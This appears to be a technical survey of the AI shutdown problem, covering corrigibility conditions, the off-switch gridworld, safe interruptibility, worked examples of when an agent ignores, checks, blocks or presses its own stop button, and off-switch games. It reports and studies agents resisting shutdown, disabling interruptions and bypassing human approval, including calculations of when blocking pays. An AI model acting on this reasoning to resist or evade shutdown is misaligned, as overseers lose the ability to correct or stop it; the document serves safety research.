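# Training an agent to accept shutdown in a partially observable toy environment

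## What it means for an agent to accept shutdown, and how this is modelled

The shutdown problem is how to build AI agents that do useful work and do not resist when people switch them off. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers study the problem in toy environments, which are small simulated worlds, often a grid of a few squares, that contain an off switch and some means of interfering with it. The question is whether training can produce an agent that accepts shutdown in such a world, even when it cannot directly see whether anyone has pressed the switch. In small gridworlds the answer is a qualified yes, since researchers have trained agents that head for their target and still stop on request. There is much less evidence that such an agent will check for a press it cannot see, or that it will behave the same way when the rewards change,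 the tasks get longer or the agent becomes more capable.

### Why an agent may resist

An agent that earns points for a task earns none after someone switches it off, so any action that keeps it running tends to raise the points it can expect. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of agents' work into shutdown tests, states the usual worry that agents with very different goals may share an incentive to avoid shutdown, because avoiding it is useful for almost any goal. This incentive can arise without a survival instinct, as long as the agent picks whichever action leads to more points.

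Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument proves less than its users claim. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on may serve one of them without serving the goals as a whole. Thorstad is addressing arguments about existential catastrophe, where the missing assumptions are large. In a toy environment, the designer builds in most of these assumptions. If coins are the only source of reward and the agent can collect more by staying on, the design gives it an incentive to stay on. The objection therefore applies more strongly to generalising from toy environments than to the toy environments themselves.

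Simple programs do not raise the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not know that people could switch it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A toy environment can test whether an agent accepts shutdown only if the agent has a way to interfere with the switch.

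### The shutdown conditions

The standard list of conditions comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who use the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with correction. They consider an agent that maximises a utility function, meaning a number attached to each possible outcome, and look for a function under which the agent will:

1. shut down if someone presses the shutdown button;
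2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about;
4. build helper agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary task.

Conditions 2 and 3 are in tension, as an invented example shows. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, and the designer gives the agent c points for shutting down when it is. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. The agent can also sacrifice 1 point of task value to obstruct the button and cut the chance of a press to 10%, which is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c. Obstruction is better for the agent than leaving the button alone when c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead sacrifice 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 90%, doing so is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving the button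 alone when c is above 10.25. The agent therefore leaves the button alone only when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interference takes only 0.1 points of task value, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent has an incentive to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and to get it pressed if the payoff is too high. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case of the second problem, an optimal agent whose reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it would pass a test of obedience without doing any work. One proposed remedy, utility indifference, compensates the agent so that it expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed.

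*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a gridworld with the same tension. The agent must reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. With no precautions, the agent scores best by walking straight to the target and refusing any request. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent scores best by detouring to the button. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, it scores best by triggering requests on purpose.

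Later authors have shortened the list. Thornley keeps three requirements: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. A gridworld agent that can only move cannot build successors and has no catastrophe to avert, so Thornley's version is the natural standard for it. An agent that meets this standard is *shutdown-corrigible*.

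### The basic terms, through one example

Consider a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a stop button on the hall wall. The flat's *state* at each step consists of where the cleaner is, which rooms are dirty and whether someone has pressed the button. The cleaner chooses an *action*, such as moving, cleaning or stopping. The designer gives it a *reward* of 1 point for each room it cleans. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the cleaner does in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and training searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

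The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts. If the battery lasts twenty steps, the horizon is at most twenty. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. A room that the cleaner will finish ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 points if γ is 0.9, and for about 0.001 points if γ is 0.5. This matters for shutdown because a patient agent loses more discounted reward from a press tomorrow than an impatient one does. According to one of Thornley's theorems, agents patient enough to be useful will sacrifice reward early on to prevent or cause a later press, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

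A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The cleaner always knows the state in an MDP, but in a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives only observations, which may be incomplete or misleading. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes a POMDP as ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩. S and A are the states and actions, Ω is the set of possible observations, T and O give the probabilities of each next state and each observation, R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and b₀ is the initial belief.

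A *belief* is the probability that the agent gives each possible hidden state. Suppose the cleaner is in the bedroom, out of sight of the hall, and somebody presses the button on one evening in ten. Its belief in a press starts at 0.1. It then hears a click. A press produces an audible click 80% of the time, and other household noises produce a similar sound on 10% of evenings without a press. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. The cleaner can carry on, stop in case the button was pressed, or use several steps to roll into the hall and look.

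### Three things called partial observability

The cleaner in the bedroom is an example of a *hidden press*, in which the human has pressed the button but the agent does not know it. The classic formal work does not cover this case. In the three-step model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again after an observation that always reveals which they did. Their theorem about obedience therefore covers an agent that *observes* a press, while their first condition requires shutdown when the button *is* pressed. These are equivalent in their model but not in the flat. Hudson extends a corrigibility result to POMDPs, but only to those in which the agent can fully observe its own goal, and shutdown in that framework is a kind of goal change.

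An *uninformed human* is a different matter. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an assistant and a human who share the same payoff but see different facts. (The original off-switch game lets an agent act, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision.) In their example the human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version a piece of file-deleting code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

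| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best joint strategy has the assistant sometimes bypass the off switch, even though it wants exactly what the human wants and the human is perfectly rational. It does so because the human would sometimes press the switch for lack of information, not because the assistant is unsure whether the switch has been pressed.

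The phrase can also refer to an agent with *no memory of earlier episodes*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) put an agent through a series of gridworlds that look identical to it. Its reward in each run depends partly on how long it chose to keep running in previous runs, but it can neither observe nor remember those choices. The researchers withhold this information so that the agent learns to vary its choices at random rather than in a fixed rotation. Within a single run, the agent sees the whole grid and the number of steps left before shutdown. Success in this setting is therefore no evidence about settings where the press is hidden, although both count as POMDPs.

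### Three kinds of evidence

A *theorem about optimal play* is a proof of what a best-scoring agent would do under given assumptions. It covers every agent that meets the assumptions, but does not show whether any training process produces such an agent. The results of Soares, Thornley and Garber are of this kind, as are worked calculations in small games. For example, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) compares a faulty agent that decides for itself whether to follow a shutdown instruction with one that has obedience hard-coded, and finds that the hard-coded agent gives the safer outcome. Nayebi comes closer to practice by allowing for learning errors and proving that the chance of a violation stays within a bound that grows with those errors. This result is still a theorem, and someone would have to train the agent and measure the errors.

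In a *simulation of a planner*, the researcher gives a program the complete rules of a toy world, and the program calculates the best course of action. It outputs a step-by-step record, so the researcher can easily see, for example, when blocking the shutdown button becomes advantageous. The results are only shown to hold for the numbers the researcher chose. Because the planner does not learn, the researcher cannot use the simulation to study how an agent behaves when half-trained or in an unfamiliar world.

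An *agent trained by reinforcement learning* starts without knowing the rules of its environment. It tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. The policy it learns can fall well short of the optimal policy described in theory. Cullen and colleagues rely on a proof that any optimal policy under their reward is both maximally useful and maximally neutral about when it stops. They trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on 200 gridworlds held back from training. The agents scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, which is respectable but clearly not optimal. Evidence from trained agents is also scarce. Cullen and colleagues list many proposals for shutdownable agents but count only three with experimental validation.

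### What a successful training result would have to show

To accept shutdown, an agent must first stop when asked. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience as shutting down with probability 1 when somebody intervenes to make the request occur. Their weaker version requires only that the agent never carries on after a request that arises without intervention. An agent that always blocks the button satisfies the weaker version because no request ever arises, so the experimenter has to force the press to test whether the agent stops.

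An environment can test for blocking and self-pressing only if the agent is able to do both. If the agent has no way to prevent a press, its failure to prevent one is not evidence that it accepts shutdown. Thornley's model gives the agent three actions: leave the button alone, so that the chance of a press is g; try to prevent the press, which lowers the chance to f; or try to cause it, which raises the chance to h. An experimenter can build the same choice into a gridworld and count how often the trained agent takes each action.

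Whether an agent checks for button presses needs a separate test. Carey and Everitt point out that agents with utility indifference need not have any incentive to make sure that they receive the correct instruction. If the cleaner in the flat expects the same reward whether or not somebody has pressed the button, going to the hall to check uses up steps and gains it nothing. It could therefore obey every press it sees, leave the button alone, and still clean the bedroom for an hour after its owner told it to stop. A fair test puts the news of a press somewhere the agent must take a few steps to reach, then checks that the agent goes to look and that what it sees changes what it does.

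The agent must also do its task competently, which rules out trivial solutions. An agent that stops on its first move never resists shutdown, and one that checks the button at every other step has only half its time left for the task. A natural baseline for competence is an agent trained on the same task without any shutdown requirement. Thornley argues that competence also matters in practice, because if the only shutdownable agents available perform poorly, developers may choose useful agents that are not shutdownable.

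## How toy shutdown environments are built, with one worked in numbers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early toy shutdown environment that researchers still use. Called the off-switch environment, it is one of a set of small grids, each built around a different safety problem.

### The off-switch level

The agent must get from its starting tile to a goal tile. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses 1 point at every step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The short route runs through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption tile. Half the time, this tile traps the agent until the episode ends, and the agent keeps losing 1 point per step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile, but reaching it requires a detour.

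*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes an environment where the route without the button takes 8 steps and the route with it takes 12. The short route scores 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it does not, for an average of −29. The detour always scores 38. An agent that maximises its expected points would press the button even if the tile trapped it only 3% of the time.

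The designers want the agent to take the short route and risk interruption. They measure this with a performance function, a second score that the agent never sees. It equals the ordinary reward in episodes without an interruption. The short route scores 42 and the detour 38. Leike and colleagues call the performance function an imperfect approximation of what they want, since it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

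Two reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow DQN, each trained on the level for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds. A2C learned to step on the button and disable the tile, while Rainbow went straight to the goal and risked being shut down. The published curves leave out the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training sometimes collapsed, so they show what each algorithm learns when training goes reasonably well.

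### Why Rainbow ignored the interruptions

Rainbow is a refinement of Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow from each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards this target:

reward received + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

A related method called Sarsa replaces the last term with the Q of the action the agent actually takes next. The two methods differ when something overrides the agent. Suppose the agent has just entered the interruption tile. Q-learning values the tile by the best action there, which is to walk on to the goal, even when the agent is about to get stuck. The short route therefore keeps its full value. Sarsa uses the forced action half the time, so it learns a much lower value for the tile, and the short route loses most of its value.

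Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, prove a general version of this. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving". An agent is *safely interruptible* if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More exactly, in the situations the agent reaches while people keep interrupting it, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of its learned policy must shrink to zero over time. Both expected rewards are calculated assuming no further interruptions.

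The definition also lets the operator start with interruptions that sometimes fail and gradually become reliable, because an agent that is always interrupted at the same place would never find out what lies beyond it. With such interruptions, enough exploration, and a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states. In one, the agent can earn 0.9 points a step without being interrupted. It can also earn 1 point a step by passing through the other state, where an interruption may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always taking the 1-point action is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the 1-point action is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions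 as part of the task stays where it can't be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include A2C, can be repaired as easily.

Rainbow's good result also depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. In the off-switch level, the interruption replaces the agent's move to the left with a move up, which leaves it in place. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the move up. If it had recorded the move to the left, it would have learned that moving left sometimes fails, and the interruption would have affected its estimates.

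Leike and colleagues explain the difference between their two agents by saying that Rainbow learns "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas A2C learns "on-policy", about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this division does not predict how an algorithm responds. They find that it depends on which action the algorithm assumes will come next:

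| What the algorithm optimises | Example | Incentive to disable an off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually collected | Evolution strategies | Yes |
| Value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | No |
| Value, assuming the next action comes from the agent's own policy | Repaired Sarsa | No |
| Value, using the next action actually carried out | Ordinary Sarsa | Yes |

Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but only one is safely interruptible. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those that score well, create a further incentive to avoid triggering an interruption.

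An agent that ignores interruptions also ignores anything else that changes its actions. In another level of AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but it then moves at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the states that followed as if it could still walk straight to the goal. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask. So a designer who picks Q-learning for its indifference to the off switch also gets an agent that does not protect itself from damage.

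Safe interruptibility is a narrower problem than accepting shutdown as this field usually defines it. The interruption takes control of the agent by force, so the agent never chooses whether to obey. Orseau and Armstrong also note that scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for by leaving its work in good order, may need a completely different solution. In Hudson's gridworld, the interruption is a request the agent can refuse, so an experimenter can test whether the agent obeys as well as whether it interferes with the switch.

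### The same level with language models

Researchers have since rerun the off-switch level with language models, which choose moves after reading a text version of the grid. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the layout and the mechanics without mentioning safety. The baselines were two fixed prompts and a method that let the model reflect on its scores between rounds. In all three runs of each baseline, the model took the 12-step route across the button. When Gallego added a one-bit warning that an action had been dangerous, the model switched to the 8-step route in every run. The warning went off exactly when the model stepped on the button, so the result shows that the model can work out which action to avoid from very little feedback, but not that it would leave alone a switch nobody had marked as dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash's results varied much more, with final scores between 0 and 42 under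 the same method.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models with even less information. They were given only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden performance score and −1.64 on the visible reward. An agent that always takes the short route would score about the same, with 42 on performance and an average of −4 on reward, since half its episodes would end at −50. The model's hidden score was almost perfect, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption tile, for an item to collect. It walked into the tile on purpose and, once stuck, concluded that it had picked the item up.

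GPT-5-mini scored −17.77 on performance and −33.36 on reward, so it often failed to reach the goal. Neither its low scores nor Qwen's high score is evidence of whether the model resists or accepts shutdown, because the off-switch level tests this clearly only for an agent that has learned what the tiles do. Reinforcement learning agents learn this over a million steps of practice, while the language models in this test had to guess it from the symbols.

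### A hidden press, worked in numbers

In the off-switch level, the agent always knows whether somebody has pressed a button. The following invented example, which uses round numbers, adds a hidden press and a choice about whether to obey. It is about the smallest shutdown POMDP in which an agent can ignore the button, check it, block it or press it.

An agent has n steps of work ahead of it and earns 1 point for each. Before work begins, a person presses the stop button with probability q = 0.1, and the agent does not see whether this has happened. The other point values are:

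- *P*, the penalty for working on after a press. The agent pays it once, however long it works.
- *c* = 0.5, the cost of looking at the button, which reveals whether the person has pressed it.
- *k* = 2, the cost of blocking the button, which the agent can do only before the person has had a chance to press it.
- *s* = 0, the reward for stopping after a press. Stopping without a press always earns 0.

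The hidden state is whether the button is down, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to it being down. Nayebi's general model similarly represents shutdown as an action, called OFF, that leads from any hidden state to a null state where the reward is 0 forever.

An agent that *ignores* the button always earns n points for its work and loses P with probability q = 0.1, so its expected score is n − qP. An agent that *looks and obeys* always loses c, then earns n if the button was not pressed and s if it was, so its expected score is (1 − q)n + qs − c. An agent that *blocks* the button earns n and loses k, so it always scores n − k. Stopping immediately scores 0 and is never the best choice in these cases.

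| | Formula | n = 10, P = 20 | n = 20, P = 20 | n = 20, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | n − qP | 8 | **18** | 10 |
| Look and obey | (1 − q)n − c + qs | **8.5** | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Block | n − k | 8 | **18** | **18** |

With ten steps of work and a penalty of 20, the agent's best choice is to look and obey. If it ignores the button, it loses 2 points on average in penalties. If it looks and obeys, it loses 1.5 points on average: half a point for looking, and 1 point because it gives up ten points of work in a tenth of cases.

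With twenty steps of work, obeying gives up twice as much, and looking does worse than both ignoring and blocking. A designer who sees the agent ignore presses might raise the penalty from 20 to 100. This makes ignoring much worse, but the agent now does best to block the button. The larger penalty doesn't make looking more attractive than blocking, because an agent that blocks the button never faces a press and an agent that looks obeys the press, so neither is penalized.

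These values are for optimal play. A learning agent has to estimate them from its own results, which vary a lot between episodes. With n = 10 and P = 20, ignoring the button earns 10 points most of the time and −10 otherwise, while looking and obeying earns 9.5 or −0.5. The agent would need to try each policy about 700 times before the half-point difference in average score reached two standard errors. An agent trained for less time could settle on ignoring the button because it has not yet seen enough presses.

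### Where the best choice changes

Looking is better than ignoring when

(1 − q)n − c + qs > n − qP

Moving the terms in n to one side and dividing by q gives

P > n − s + c/q

With s = 0 this becomes P > n + c/q, or P > n + 5 with the numbers above. The calculation assumes that the agent obeys once it knows about a press. An agent that knows about a press gets 0 for stopping and n − P for carrying on, so it obeys if P > n. Any penalty large enough to make looking worthwhile therefore also makes obeying worthwhile. At n = 20 and P = 20, the penalty is too small to make looking worthwhile, and even an agent that knows about the press gains nothing by stopping.

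Blocking is better than looking when

n − k > (1 − q)n − c + qs

which simplifies to

n > s + (k − c)/q

With s = 0, blocking is the better choice once n is above 15, whatever the value of P. Blocking is better than ignoring when P > k/q. Here k/q is 20, so the two tie in both columns of the table where P is 20.

The three boundaries meet at n = 15 and P = 20, where every option is worth 13. For tasks shorter than 15 steps, the designer can get the agent to look and obey by setting P above n + 5. For longer tasks, no penalty makes the agent look and obey. It ignores the button if P is below 20 and blocks it if P is above 20.

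The designer can change the other numbers instead, but each change has limits. Making the button harder to block works only if k, the reward lost by blocking, grows with the length of the task. It has to exceed 2.5 at twenty steps and 10.5 at a hundred. Making the button easier to check helps less, because even if looking loses no reward, the agent blocks when n is above 20. Making presses rarer raises both thresholds, so the agent blocks only in longer tasks but needs a larger penalty before it will look. If q is 0.01, the agent does not block until n exceeds 150, but it looks only if P is above n + 50. If q is 0.5, looking is worthwhile once P is above n + 1, but so is blocking once n is above 3. A designer who makes presses common in training to give the agent practice at obeying them therefore also makes blocking attractive in much shorter tasks.

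Discounting effectively shortens the task. With a discount factor of γ, n steps of work are worth (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) instead of n, and this value replaces n in all the formulas as long as all deductions from the agent's reward come at the start. With γ = 0.9, the work can never be worth more than 10 points, so the agent never reaches the blocking threshold of 15, however long the task lasts. With γ = 0.95, it reaches the threshold at 28 steps. A more patient agent can therefore block the button in an environment where a less patient one would leave it alone, as Thornley's theorem about patience would lead us to expect. Later sections cover published results on changed rewards and horizons.

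### Paying the agent to stop

So far, stopping has earned the agent nothing. If the designer sets s equal to n, the agent gets as much for obeying a press as for doing the work, which is the exact compensation behind utility indifference. Neither threshold then depends on the length of the task, so the same penalty works for short and long tasks. Looking is better than ignoring when P > c/q = 5, and blocking is better than looking only if k < c, which is false here.

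The penalty is still necessary, since compensation alone gives the agent no reason to spend half a point on looking.

If s is too large, the agent scores highest by causing its own shutdown. Let n = 5, s = 10 and P = 20, and suppose the agent can press its own button but loses 1 point for doing so. Pressing the button and stopping is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Looking and obeying is worth 5, and ignoring and blocking are each worth 3, so the agent does best to press its own button before doing any work.

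Pressing its own button is better than looking and obeying when

s − 1 > (1 − q)n − c + qs

which, with these numbers, means that s exceeds n by more than about 0.56. Blocking is better than looking when s falls short of n by more than 15. The designer therefore has a wide margin for paying too little and a narrow one for paying too much. The difference comes from how rare presses are. Blocking prevents a press that had only a 10% chance of happening, so the agent gains a tenth of the difference between n and s. Pressing its own button brings about a shutdown that had a 90% chance of not happening, so it gains nine tenths of the difference. A designer who is unsure how much work remains would do better to guess low, although too low a guess also raises the penalty needed to make the agent look.

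### Acting on an uncertain signal

So far, the agent could find out for certain whether the button had been pressed by looking. Now suppose it cannot inspect or block the button, and its only evidence is a warning light that is on 80% of the time after a press and 20% of the time without one. The agent has ten steps of work left, P is 20 and s is 0.

The agent starts with a belief of 0.1 that there has been a press and sees the light on. By Bayes' rule its belief becomes

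(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Continuing to work is worth n − P × belief, or 10 − 20 × 0.31 ≈ 3.8 points, while stopping is worth 0. The agent should therefore keep working, even though the light is on and is right four times out of five, because presses are so rare that most "on" readings are false alarms.

If the light gives a second "on" reading, with an error that is independent of the first, the belief becomes

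(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.064 / 0.1 = 0.64

Continuing to work is now worth 10 − 20 × 0.64 = −2.8 points, so the agent should stop. Stopping becomes the better choice once the belief passes n/P, which is 0.5 here. With n = 20 and P = 100, this threshold would be 0.2, and a single "on" reading would be enough to make the agent stop. If P were 20 instead, the threshold would be 1, and no number of readings would be enough.

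An agent that keeps working when it believes there is a 0.31 chance the button has been pressed will disobey a real press in 31% of the cases where it sees a single "on" reading. It does this because of the point values, not because it has misread the light. A designer who wants it to stop after one reading has to raise P above about 32.5, which is 10 divided by the unrounded belief.

The same numbers determine how many points the agent should give up for information. At the start, one reading of the light is worth nothing, because the agent will keep working whatever the light shows. Two readings together are worth 0.28 points, because there is a 10% chance that both are "on", and stopping then saves 2.8 points. A clear view of the button is worth 1 point before the agent has seen the light, and about 3.1 points after one "on" reading. So an agent is choosing correctly if it refuses to give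 up half a point to look at the light but gives up half a point to walk to the button. To test whether a trained agent checks for presses, an experimenter must offer evidence good enough to change what the agent should do.

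## The view that uncertainty about human wishes makes an agent defer

In the previous section's worked example, pressing the button gave the agent no information about whether its work was worth doing. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, start from a different kind of agent, one that aims to get a human what they want but is unsure what that is. A press gives this agent useful information, because people tend to press the button when the agent is about to do something they would dislike.

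The results in this section are theorems and calculations about optimal play, and nobody trained an agent to obtain them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that is considering a single action. The action has a value U to the human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three options:

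- *act* at once, which bypasses the human and yields U;
- *wait*, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it (yielding U) or switch the agent off (yielding 0);
- *switch itself off*, which yields 0.

The agent and the human receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The agent doesn't know U, so it values waiting at the average of this over its belief, E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0,

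E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the agent believes that the action is worth 10 points with probability 0.9 and −20 points with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points on average, while waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. So the agent defers even though it is 90% sure that the action is good.

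This result is strong because the agent has no reason to disable the switch or to switch itself off, and it has a reason to carry out good actions. The designer also doesn't have to find the right payoff for shutdown, which was the main difficulty for the agents discussed so far.

The same calculation gives the agent a reason to look for a button press it cannot see. If the human had already decided whether to press the button, and the agent had to walk across the room to find out, the walk would be worth up to 2 points. An agent with utility indifference need not have this reason. However, the off-switch game contains no hidden press, since an agent that waits always learns the human's answer.

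The argument depends on the human's decision being connected to U. Suppose lightning controls the switch instead, and the agent stays on with probability 0.9 whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points, less than acting is worth. The agent in the previous section's shutdown POMDP was in this position, because the person pressed the button 10% of the time however valuable the work was.

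The agent's deference also depends on its being unsure. If the agent is certain that U is 10, acting and waiting for a rational human are both worth 10, so the slightest chance of a mistaken refusal makes acting better. The 2025 paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches the same conclusion in a different model, proving that when the human is imperfect, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

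A designer who makes the agent as uncertain as possible so that it defers also makes it less useful to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this for an agent that gives too little weight to evidence about what its user wants. The agent defers more readily, but it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose between, because an agent that has learned little about the user is also bad at picking which action to propose.

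### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deference can be a mistake, using the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not. In less extreme cases, each side has an advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the agent may reason better and process data faster, as in millisecond stock trading, while the human still knows more about U.

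To model an imperfect human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the probability that the human allows the action at

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures human error. If it is close to 0, the human almost always decides correctly, and if it is very large, the decision is close to a coin toss. Mistakes are more common when less is at stake. With β = 1, the human wrongly refuses an action worth 1 point 27% of the time, but an action worth 3 points only 5% of the time.

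Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove exactly where deference ends when the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The agent acts without asking if μ is above this range and switches itself off without asking if μ is below it. At the boundary it is indifferent.

If μ is positive, the agent's alternative to waiting is acting. The two differ only when the human refuses, so the expected utility of acting exceeds that of waiting by the average of the product of U and the chance of refusal, 1/(1 + e^(U/β)). This chance is e^(−U/2β) multiplied by a function that is symmetric around 0. Multiplying a normal curve by e^(−U/2β) gives another normal curve, apart from a constant, with its mean lowered by σ²/(2β). If the new mean is 0, the contributions from positive and negative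 values of U cancel out, and waiting is as good as acting. Waiting is worse than acting if the new mean is above 0 and better if it is below 0.

The threshold has an odd consequence, which the following numbers show:

| μ | σ | β | σ²/(2β) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | Act |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.1 | Wait |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.6 | Act |

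The only difference between the two rows is that every payoff in the second is three times as large, yet the agent switches from bypassing the human to deferring. Tripling the payoffs triples μ but multiplies σ² by nine. In this example, the agent switches when the payoffs reach twice their original size.

In the third row, β triples along with the payoffs, so the human is as likely to make a mistake as in the first row, and the agent acts again. The reversal therefore occurs only if larger payoffs make the human more reliable. That may be reasonable for real people, who take more care when more is at stake. But points in a toy environment are an arbitrary unit, and a designer who triples all the rewards without adjusting the simulated human's β changes the optimal behaviour.

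*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) instead describes the game with the probability p that acting is the better choice and the probability r that the human decides rationally. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1, and an irrational human always chooses wrongly. Waiting is then worth p + r − 1, acting is worth 2p − 1, and switching off is worth 0. The agent does best to wait when r is greater than both p and 1 − p, that is, when the human is more likely to be right than the agent is. Multiplying the payoffs by three makes no difference here because the human's error rate is fixed.

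Both versions imply that an agent will defer less as it learns more. Suppose μ = 1 and β = 1, and the agent starts with a variance σ² of 4. The threshold is 2, so it defers. It then receives independent readings of the human's wishes, each with a noise variance of 4, which happen to leave its mean at 1. After one reading, its variance is 2 and the threshold is exactly 1. After two, the threshold is 0.67 and the agent stops deferring. This loss of deference is known as the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the agent has learned correctly, because the agent then does what the human wants anyway, but it is dangerous if the agent has become confident in something false.

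Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in their game, and that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on how information reaches the agent as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated.

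Agents that would defer alone may also stop deferring when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, overseen by one manager with β = 1. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with σ = 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the payoff is a weighted average of the two values. Alone, each agent would defer because 0.48 is just below the threshold of 0.5. When there are two agents, the manager might approve only the other agent's campaign, and each agent can rule that out by launching its own. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking. The problem disappears if the two campaigns' payoffs are added instead of averaged.

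### When the human knows less than the agent

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the partially observable off-switch game. The state of the world is random, and the human and the assistant each receive an observation that may reveal only part of it. The assistant then has the same three options as before. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

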